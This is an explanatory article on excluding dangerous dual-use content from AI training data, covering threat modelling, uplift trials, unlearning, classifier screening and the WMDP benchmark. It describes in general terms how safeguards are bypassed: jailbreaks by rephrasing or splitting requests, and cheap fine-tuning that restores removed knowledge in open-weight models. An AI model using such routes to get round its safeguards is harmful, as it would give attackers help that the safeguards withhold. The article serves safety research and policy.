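# Deciding whether to exclude dangerous technical content from AI training data

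## What it means to exclude content from training

Data exclusion, also called data filtering, means removing material from an AI model's training data before training. Developers routinely filter out duplicates, spam and abusive text. Deciding whether to exclude dual-use content, which is information that serves both legitimate work and serious harm, is harder. Some of the text from which a model learns biology or programming could also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

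BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, points out that the same facts about viruses could help one person design a vaccine and another design a new pathogen. Similarly, an engineer trying to repair a program looks for the same flaws as an intruder trying to break in. Whether such information helps or harms depends on who uses it, and a document's contents don't determine that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on context among the reasons why filtering is difficult, along with its cost, its errors and the many languages of the internet.

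### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting those numbers. The training software feeds the model text as tokens (words or fragments of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. The resulting base model has learned a broad range of facts and skills from the text but has not been trained in how to deal with users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as giving models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

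Annealing, which many developers call midtraining, comes next. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training in which developers mix specialised data, such as code or mathematics, with the general corpus. This phase is typically much shorter than pretraining. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model whose training data is public, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, about a sixtieth as much. The developers then used a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents.

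Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on example answers, reward answers that people rate highly, and, in subjects such as mathematics, reward answers that a program confirms are correct. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Other people can also fine-tune a model after its developer has finished with it. For example, a hospital might use radiology reports, or an attacker might use the material that the developer left out.

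Developers can leave content out at each stage of training, since they select the data for each one. *Olmo 3*'s developers drew their pretraining mix from a pool of 9 trillion tokens and their 100 billion midtraining tokens from a specialised pool of 2 trillion. Leaving text out is therefore an ordinary part of building a model, and safety is one more criterion for choosing what to leave out.

A filter that covers only the pretraining corpus may miss a good deal, because annealing adds specialist text near the end of training. Liu and colleagues trained small models on general web text, mixed in specialist data part of the way through, and then fine-tuned them on particular tasks. For their one-billion-parameter model, a mix containing code cut the prediction error on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, while mixes built around mathematics, instructions or general knowledge left it practically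 unchanged. This suggests that specialist text mixed into general training data can noticeably improve a model at the subject of that text. However, the experiment did not concern dangerous content. Code also made up a fifth of the mix and entered about a tenth of the way through training, so the result does not show that a little specialist text added near the end would do as much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with and without certain biology text, filtered both the pretraining and the annealing data.

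### What each safeguard leaves inside the model

Developers have three other ways to limit what a model will do for a user, all of them applied after the model has learned the content.

In refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, the developer rewards the model during post-training for declining dangerous requests. The weights still hold what the model learned in pretraining, and users can often get at it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, which is called jailbreaking. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Fine-tuning can also bring the knowledge back. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely changes the capabilities themselves.

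Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. The developer specifies a forget set, the knowledge the model should lack, and a retain set, the knowledge it should keep. As *ConceptGuard* (2026) formulates it, an unlearning procedure then modifies the model to minimise the influence of the forget set while preserving performance on the retain set and on general tasks. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so that each update makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Another, which *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses as a comparison, pushes the model's internal representation of that text towards a random direction and holds its representation of everything else in place.

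Current unlearning methods may only hide the knowledge they are supposed to erase. Rathi and Radford review several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning on the unwanted subject restored it, and *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as a candidate solution rather than a settled one. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) observe in *Mark, Don't Erase* that hazardous and harmless expertise in a field share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so both unlearning and refusal training tend to suppress the harmless expertise too.

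Screening leaves the model unchanged and adds checks around it. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, examine requests and answers and intervene when they detect likely misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The underlying model kept its full capability, and Anthropic offered it as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, the successors Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one model.

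Screens of this kind have become hard to bypass. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a paid search for flaws without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with many kinds of forbidden request. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

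If dangerous content is excluded from training, the model should have no knowledge of it for a jailbreak to uncover. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the O'Brien experiments, explains that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about. In practice the ignorance is partial, because filters miss documents and a model may develop an ability from harmless text. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at one step in designing gene therapies, although the company had not explicitly trained them for that task. Excluding a list of forbidden documents would not reliably have prevented this. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dual-use information placed in the prompt, which matters now that many models can search the web.

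One objection to exclusion is that a model may need to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Some evidence supports this for abusive language. Two research groups, led by Maini and by Li, filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that toxicity is a propensity, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge, whereas scientific and engineering facts come from a small subset of documents and are therefore easier to withhold. Rathi and Radford provide some support for this. They filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Exclusion and refusal training therefore seem able to work together for technical content.

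### Why public weights change the problem

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed runs the model on machines it controls, and users reach it through an application or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and change them. Bengio and colleagues note that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that open weights let groups without that much money study models, adapt them to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own computers.

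Most safeguards work poorly under these conditions. A screening classifier is a separate program, so a person running a downloaded model can simply leave it out. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights themselves, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a short run of fine-tuning can undo either at negligible cost. According to EleutherAI, users can also remove such protections by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. The developer cannot then fix the problem, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

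Exclusion is harder to undo than safeguards added after pretraining because the attacker has to teach the model a missing subject instead of recovering knowledge that was suppressed. Researchers call this tamper resistance, meaning the amount of further training it takes to give a model the capability its developer withheld. Maiwald and colleagues judge stringent filtering before pretraining to be the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, by orders of magnitude over later interventions. But they also estimate that reversing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that text to be the main obstacle. The material for WMDP, a public test of less sensitive knowledge that researchers use as a proxy for the dangerous kind, cost more than $200,000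 to produce, and hazardous material might be even harder to assemble. It is not yet known how good the attacker's data would have to be.

Excluding dangerous content is still useful when a developer keeps its model's weights closed, because thieves could steal the weights and run the model without the developer's screening. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Exclusion matters more when a developer is about to publish the weights, because it then has to rely mostly on the model never having learned the content, whereas a developer with closed weights can combine several imperfect safeguards and correct them over time.

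### Including, excluding and restricting

A developer can include dual-use text in its training data, exclude it, or restrict it. Restricting it means that only some people get the benefit of the content. Anthropic does this by controlling who may use the unscreened version of a model. EleutherAI suggests instead training the model without the content and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. The developer must keep control of the weights in the first case and the database in the second, so restriction is of little use to a developer that wants to publish everything.

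Whichever course the developer takes, it can leave in material that helps an attacker and take out material that other people need. For a filter, recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of the target material that the filter removed, and precision is the share of the removed material that it was right to remove. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that would really help an attacker, and a filter removes 3,000 documents, including 900 of those 1,000. It has missed 100 dangerous documents and removed 2,100 harmless ones, so its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 30 per cent. A stricter setting would catch some of the missed documents but remove more harmless ones, and a looser setting would keep more harmless documents but miss more dangerous ones, so improving both measures requires a better filter.

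How much each error matters depends partly on whether the developer can reverse it. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's screens to be cautious, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and at launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the company later made an update to the biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives". It could do this without changing the model. Removing too much from the training data takes longer to fix, because the developer has to retrain the model or at least train it further on the missing material. If the developer leaves too much in, it can correct the error by adding a screen while the weights are closed, but not once they are public.

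A developer cannot weigh these errors sensibly without first knowing whom it is trying to stop, so the decision has a natural order:

1. Model the threat: who might do harm with the model, by what route, and what they lack at present.
2. Define, with the help of experts, the content that would supply what they lack.
3. Train comparable models with and without that content, and measure what its removal prevents and what it costs.
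4. Turn the definition into a working filter, and choose how strict to make it.
5. Judge the result against the less drastic options, and disclose enough for outsiders to check it.

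## Starting from the threat: who could misuse the model, and what they lack

Threat modelling, the first step in the decision, is already well established in computer security. A developer that wants to use it to choose training data has to answer five questions:

1. Who is the actor, and what training, money, time and help do they have?
2. What harm could they cause?
3. What steps lead to that harm?
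4. Which of those steps stops them now?
5. Would text in the training data get them past it?

The fifth question matters because excluding data only affects obstacles that come from missing knowledge. It doesn't affect the other reasons an attacker might fail, such as a supplier refusing an order, the money running out, the police noticing, or nobody involved being good at laboratory work.

### Describing the actor and the route

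Terms such as "non-expert" can cover quite different people. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For biology, they accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons covers people who have completed a science degree. A document that would be new to a participant in the study might therefore be familiar to someone covered by Anthropic's threshold.

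*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing every threat actor by the same six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Developers would write the description before testing a model, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. This would make it harder to change the description afterwards to suit the result.

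The route to an attack needs similar treatment. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model from Meta, outside experts divided the laboratory part of a biological attack into broad phases: obtaining an agent, producing it, and processing it afterwards. They identified the work each phase requires, and the team then wrote questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting failed experiments. The questions concern less harmful agents with similar properties, so they test dangerous knowledge indirectly.

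Dividing the route to a weapon into phases helps because evidence of AI assistance usually concerns only one of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects examples from several phases, including software that plans gene-editing experiments for non-experts and a system that uses smart glasses to guide laboratory workers. None of them covers a whole route. Help with one phase makes an attack more likely only if that phase was stopping the attacker, or if the help saves enough time and money to overcome a different obstacle.

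### Two thresholds and the text behind them

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. A well-resourced team could use a CB-2 model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

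| Question | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor? | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team |
| What is the harm? | Catastrophe from a known kind of weapon | Catastrophe from a new kind of weapon |
| What stops them now? | Too little specialist and practical knowledge | No access to a leading specialist |
| Which text might help? | Practical, specialist writing about known weapons | Current research papers, data and design methods |
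| What could exclusion do? | Withhold part of the missing knowledge | Little, because the team can read the papers itself |

Anthropic specifies the actors, the harms and the obstacle for CB-2. The other entries are inferences, because the thresholds describe what a model can do and don't mention particular training data.

Excluding textbook facts would do little to stop either kind of attacker. A person with a biology degree has already read the textbooks, and a well-resourced team can hire people who have. The exclusion would also make the model less useful to students and nurses. Against the CB-1 actor, a developer would do better to exclude the narrower body of writing that connects general science to a working weapon. For the CB-2 team, the relevant text is current research, much of which also helps people develop vaccines and drugs. Excluding it would make the model much less useful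 for that work, and the team's own scientists could still find and understand the papers.

In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-1, models answer practical virology questions that include images. Opus 5 scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.221. Knowledge from specialist text could plausibly help with such questions. For CB-2, Anthropic gave models unpublished biological sequences and asked them to predict how the sequences would behave or to design better ones. The training data could not have contained the answers, so these tests measure skill in analysis. Removing writing about weapons would probably not remove that skill.

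Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not reach CB-2, partly because of its performance on a longer project. Models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Claude Mythos 5 produced all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none, because the model repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. This failure had little to do with missing facts, so filtering training documents would have little effect on whether the next model avoids it.

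Withholding information may do little to stop the most capable attackers. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter.

### If the text is already online

The relevant measure for deciding on exclusion is marginal risk, which Zhang describes as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. One objection to exclusion is that an attacker can download the same papers online, so a model that learned from them seems to add nothing, and removing them only inconveniences everyone else.

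The reply is that people often can't use documents they can download. A newcomer has to find the relevant papers among thousands, understand them, reconcile their differences and work out what went wrong when a step fails. A model can gather the material, explain it at the user's level and correct mistakes as they arise. The disagreement is then about how much more a model helps than a search engine does, and researchers can measure that. The difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them.

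*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models helped novices a great deal with work done on a computer. The researchers gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the assisted novices did better than the experts on three of them. For one long task, the researchers gave the novices the published paper on which the task was based. They think this probably reduced the measured uplift, because the internet group didn't have to find the key source themselves.

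The study was small, with ten people without scientific backgrounds answering the written questions and 47 people with technical backgrounds doing the programming tasks. Still, the comparison group did much worse even though it could search the whole web, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's help is irrelevant when the information is already online.

Gupta and colleagues found more mixed results in a much larger study. They had 527 participants write attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some used a search engine, some used a pre-release model, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts who did not know which plans involved the model then graded them. The researchers counted uplift as material only if an improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new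 and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and chemical plans did not, although the experts rated 19 per cent of the model-assisted biological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones as having expert-level instruction. A model can therefore give expert-quality answers without adding much to what its users could do without it.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap between the studies. Zhang and colleagues set problems with checkable answers, whereas the many steps of an attack plan have to work together, and some depend on money or secrecy. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' grades are only estimates of what would have worked. The availability argument seems reasonable for simple facts that the actor could look up and apply without help, but it's much weaker when the actor has the documents and can't understand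 them.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Someone who can answer questions on a screen may still be unable to produce anything in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they fairly approximate the less experienced people whom CB-1 covers.

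The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a non-pathogenic virus as a stand-in. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

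The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference easily explained by chance. The largest effect on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

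The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

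Specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected more: the specialists predicted 12 per cent and the forecasters 27 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would be accompanied by a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that most of the other obstacles to causing an outbreak would remain.

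The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The trial may also have understated what models can do. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors points out that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well and that useful tools built on top of a model can take months to appear. The author also stresses that the trial covered only novices. Trials with teams of experts, which CB-2 would require, are much harder to recruit for and to score.

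### Why the result is already ageing

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many people in the DNA assembly task had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. Many readers had taken the trial as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to write down, protects against misuse by novices. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of laboratory skill. But only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent.

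The models had often given bad advice about those choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. This matters for exclusion because choosing the right materials depends on knowledge and reasoning, which training can improve, whereas manual skill comes from practice.

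Manual skill may also be less of a barrier than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which experts had expected beginners to find difficult. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks, so the whole project can be hard even when individual techniques are easy.

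Automation could lower this barrier further. Researchers in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

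Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they give only a rough upper limit on how much help those users would lose if dangerous text were excluded from that model's training data. They may lose much less, because some of the help comes from general reasoning and from harmless material that stays in the corpus. Measuring the actual loss requires comparing models trained with and without the text.

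### How release, search and inference change the answer

A developer that keeps its weights closed can write a threat model for its current users and revise it when new evidence arrives. METR proposes running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests in between, but only where the developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that publishes its weights can't tighten the safeguards on copies people already have, so its threat model has to cover anyone who might obtain one, including people who will fine-tune the model and connect it to tools that don't exist yet. Failing to find uplift with current tools is therefore weaker evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

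Open release also complicates the comparison. Meta compared its Code World Model with similarly capable open models already available to the public, and found that it did no better on the questions about laboratory work. This comparison is sensible because an attacker could download one of the other models instead. However, if every developer compares its model with the last release, the risk can rise in small steps, none of which looks important. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as internet search without AI, would show the accumulated change.

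Excluding an easily found document from training data does little if the model can search, because a filtered model can still use what it reads in the prompt. Exclusion has more effect on material that is scarce, scattered or hard to recognise as relevant, because the model may not know what to search for. A company that runs the search tool itself can monitor or block searches, but the user of a downloaded model can connect any search tool.

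Exclusion is also weaker when a model can infer the missing facts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5, like the Mythos-class models before it, beat a standard application of a specialist protein model without any training examples for the task. Developers therefore have to distinguish between facts that a capable model may work out from general principles and facts that people can only learn by experiment. Excluding text should protect the experimental facts for longer.

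AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may increase the number of people who could dangerously misuse a model. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that a team at the research organisation RAND has been studying how agents lower the expertise needed to make biological weapons. Steph Guerra, lead author of the team's August report, told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds.

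### Signs of a poor threat model

The clearest warning sign is a threat model that includes a subject but no actor. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve leading developers as of April 2026 and found that those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either CBRN weapons or computer attacks. If the only guidance is the word "virology", the people building a filter cannot tell whether to exclude an undergraduate textbook. They will probably either remove the whole subject or draw the line wherever the filter works best.

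Vague adjectives cause a milder version of the same problem. Several policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining what those people know or can afford. Zhang also observes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no descriptions of threat actors.

A developer's evidence can also be faulty. A high score on a biology test shows what a model can answer, but a comparison group is needed to show what the model adds. In the Amazon-led study, expert-level instruction appeared in all four domains but material uplift in only one. A threat model is also of little use for choosing training data if the obstacle it identifies is access to materials or equipment.

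Finally, a developer should state which models and tools its threat model assumes, and what would lead it to revise that threat model. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial had access to models that chose the wrong materials. If a developer cites the trial as evidence that novices still can't get useful help from a model released in late 2026, it needs to show that the newer model makes the same mistakes.

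## Defining the dangerous content with the help of experts

Once a threat model has identified what an attacker lacks, the developer has to work out which documents would supply it. A large training corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many to judge one by one, so the developer needs a written definition that people and programs can apply consistently. Specialists need to help write this definition, because a software engineer can't easily tell a routine laboratory paper from one that solves a problem a weapon-maker would face.

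### Why naming a subject is not enough

The simplest definition would be a subject heading, such as virology, but researchers have treated that subject in three incompatible ways. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) counted introductory virology as knowledge that a model should keep. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped heavily with the knowledge they were trying to remove. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous, counted virology as part of the medical knowledge their model should lack.

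Each choice suited its experiment, but none would work for a developer that wants to exclude practical details about misusing a virus while keeping the kind of vaccine explanation a nurse might give a patient.

Judging documents one at a time is still difficult because the harm depends on the reader. O'Brien and colleagues note that attempts to draw a precise boundary usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. The developer doesn't know who will use the model, so it can't define dangerous content by the reader's intentions. It can instead consider whether a document would give the actor in the threat model something they lack.

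Documents that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Governments have long recognised this problem with secrets. US rules, for example, allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately. The problem is worse for a language model, which can draw on thousands of documents in one answer. Li and colleagues dealt with it by dividing an attack into components and concentrating on those with mainly offensive uses, because defenders and ordinary engineers need many of the others. Removing knowledge of some components should make the whole attack harder, so a developer need not remove them all.

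A whole document may also be the wrong unit to classify. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and that a model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it. A definition should therefore specify whether one dangerous paragraph is enough to exclude a textbook.

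### Content and influence

All these definitions describe a document's content, but the developer wants to control the document's influence, meaning how much training on it changes what the model can do. A document may make a model better at a task without containing any of the answers.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this by tracing models' answers back to their training data. The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with a formula:

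influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the document, θ is the model's weights, f measures the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. The two ∇ terms describe how f and L change as the weights change, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the overall training error in each direction. A document scores highly if learning to predict it also makes the answer more probable.

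Ruis and colleagues applied the formula to two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematics problem, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

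The influential documents for mathematics often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or code that solved a similar problem with different numbers. A document that helped with one problem also tended to help with others of the same type, whereas each factual question depended on its own set of documents. Individual documents also mattered less for mathematics problems than for factual questions.

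Defining dangerous text by its content probably works better for specific facts than for reasoning. If an attacker needs an obscure measurement, removing the few documents that report it may be enough. But a model may have learned how to work out why an experiment failed from thousands of harmless documents about other experiments, and removing all of those would make the model less useful to scientists.

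The study covered only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, so it's unclear how far the pattern holds for laboratory work, which mixes facts with reasoning. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so some of the missing answers may have been in documents outside the sample. But Ruis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on text with a more abstract connection to the answer. If that continues, definitions based on content will miss more of the relevant text as models grow.

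In practice, developers define dangerous text by its content and then train a model without it to see how much ability remains. They can't simply define it by its influence on the model's answers instead, because ranking an entire pretraining corpus this way for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining the model, and developers can do it only after the model has learned from the text.

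### Who judged earlier disputes over publication

Scientists and governments faced similar questions about publishing long before language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the problem in *Information Hazards*, defining such hazards as risks from spreading "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out that some information is especially powerful, even if it is already public.

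Data exclusion works best against data hazards, because fairly few documents contain the details. Ideas are much harder to exclude, since newspapers, novels and policy reports repeat them. Attention hazards are a concern for the people writing the definition, because an attacker can use a list of the most dangerous documents to choose what to read.

In March 2012 the US government took a narrower approach, adopting a policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. The policy covered only work that involved at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. A second policy in 2014 made universities and other institutions responsible for the first review of their own research. Lists like these are easy to apply consistently, but they miss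 dangerous methods that don't involve a listed pathogen or toxin.

The government adopted the first policy during a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers on how the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. The teams argued that the findings would help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security specialists, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

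In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a different group, mostly influenza researchers and public health officials, who instead favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. One practical difficulty with redacting the papers was that health laboratories around the world might need the missing details, and nobody had a system for deciding which laboratories should receive them or for keeping the information secure afterwards.

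The US board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to publish one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the meeting had favoured that outcome and that the board had not heard from enough disinterested experts. The journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

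The two groups had assessed the same research differently, and the choice of judges probably affected the outcome as much as any written definition did. The dispute also arose only after the teams had done the experiments and written the papers. Developers choosing training data have an easier decision in one respect, because the text they exclude stays available to scientists elsewhere. Their decision is harder in another respect, because the US board had only two papers to read, while a developer has to turn its experts' judgement into a rule for documents that the experts will never see.

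### How experts wrote WMDP

WMDP is one of the most widely used attempts to define dangerous content for AI with the help of experts. Li and colleagues first had academics and technical consultants discuss how a model might help someone develop a biological, chemical or computer attack. The experts then wrote four-choice questions about knowledge that an attacker might need. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and it cost more than $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's original announcement, gave a total of 4,157 questions, rather than 3,668.

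The test couldn't include the most dangerous knowledge, because a public list of questions and correct answers would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore tested for three kinds of proxy knowledge. Some questions cover research that someone would have to understand before doing something more dangerous. Others cover material close to the sensitive part of a subject, or one component of a larger attack. They reasoned that a model without the proxy knowledge would probably lack the dangerous knowledge too.

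At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team immediately removed any that specialists flagged as sensitive. In discussions, most of the concern seemed to be about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the test against US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information.

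This screening also let the team test the proxy. They had removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them private. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on both the public and the private questions, before and after applying an unlearning method. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar each time. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one method, so it doesn't establish that the public questions would be a good proxy for a much more capable model.

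Li and colleagues also had to judge how useful the knowledge was to other people. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, because removing it would harm legitimate users. But they included one area of virology that supports gene therapy because they thought the public would gain little from wide access to it, though someone developing gene therapies might disagree. They were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge would do more good than harm, so they used the chemistry questions only to test models and didn't try to make a model forget the answers.

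Their unlearning results illustrate how removing content defined as dangerous can also remove harmless knowledge. One model's score on college biology fell only from 68.1 to 63.2 per cent, but its score on introductory virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, about what it would get by guessing. This was partly because of the method. The team had collected harmless biology papers for the model to retain, but used general encyclopedia text instead because the method worked better with it, so the training didn't specify which parts of virology to keep.

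### How informative WMDP still is

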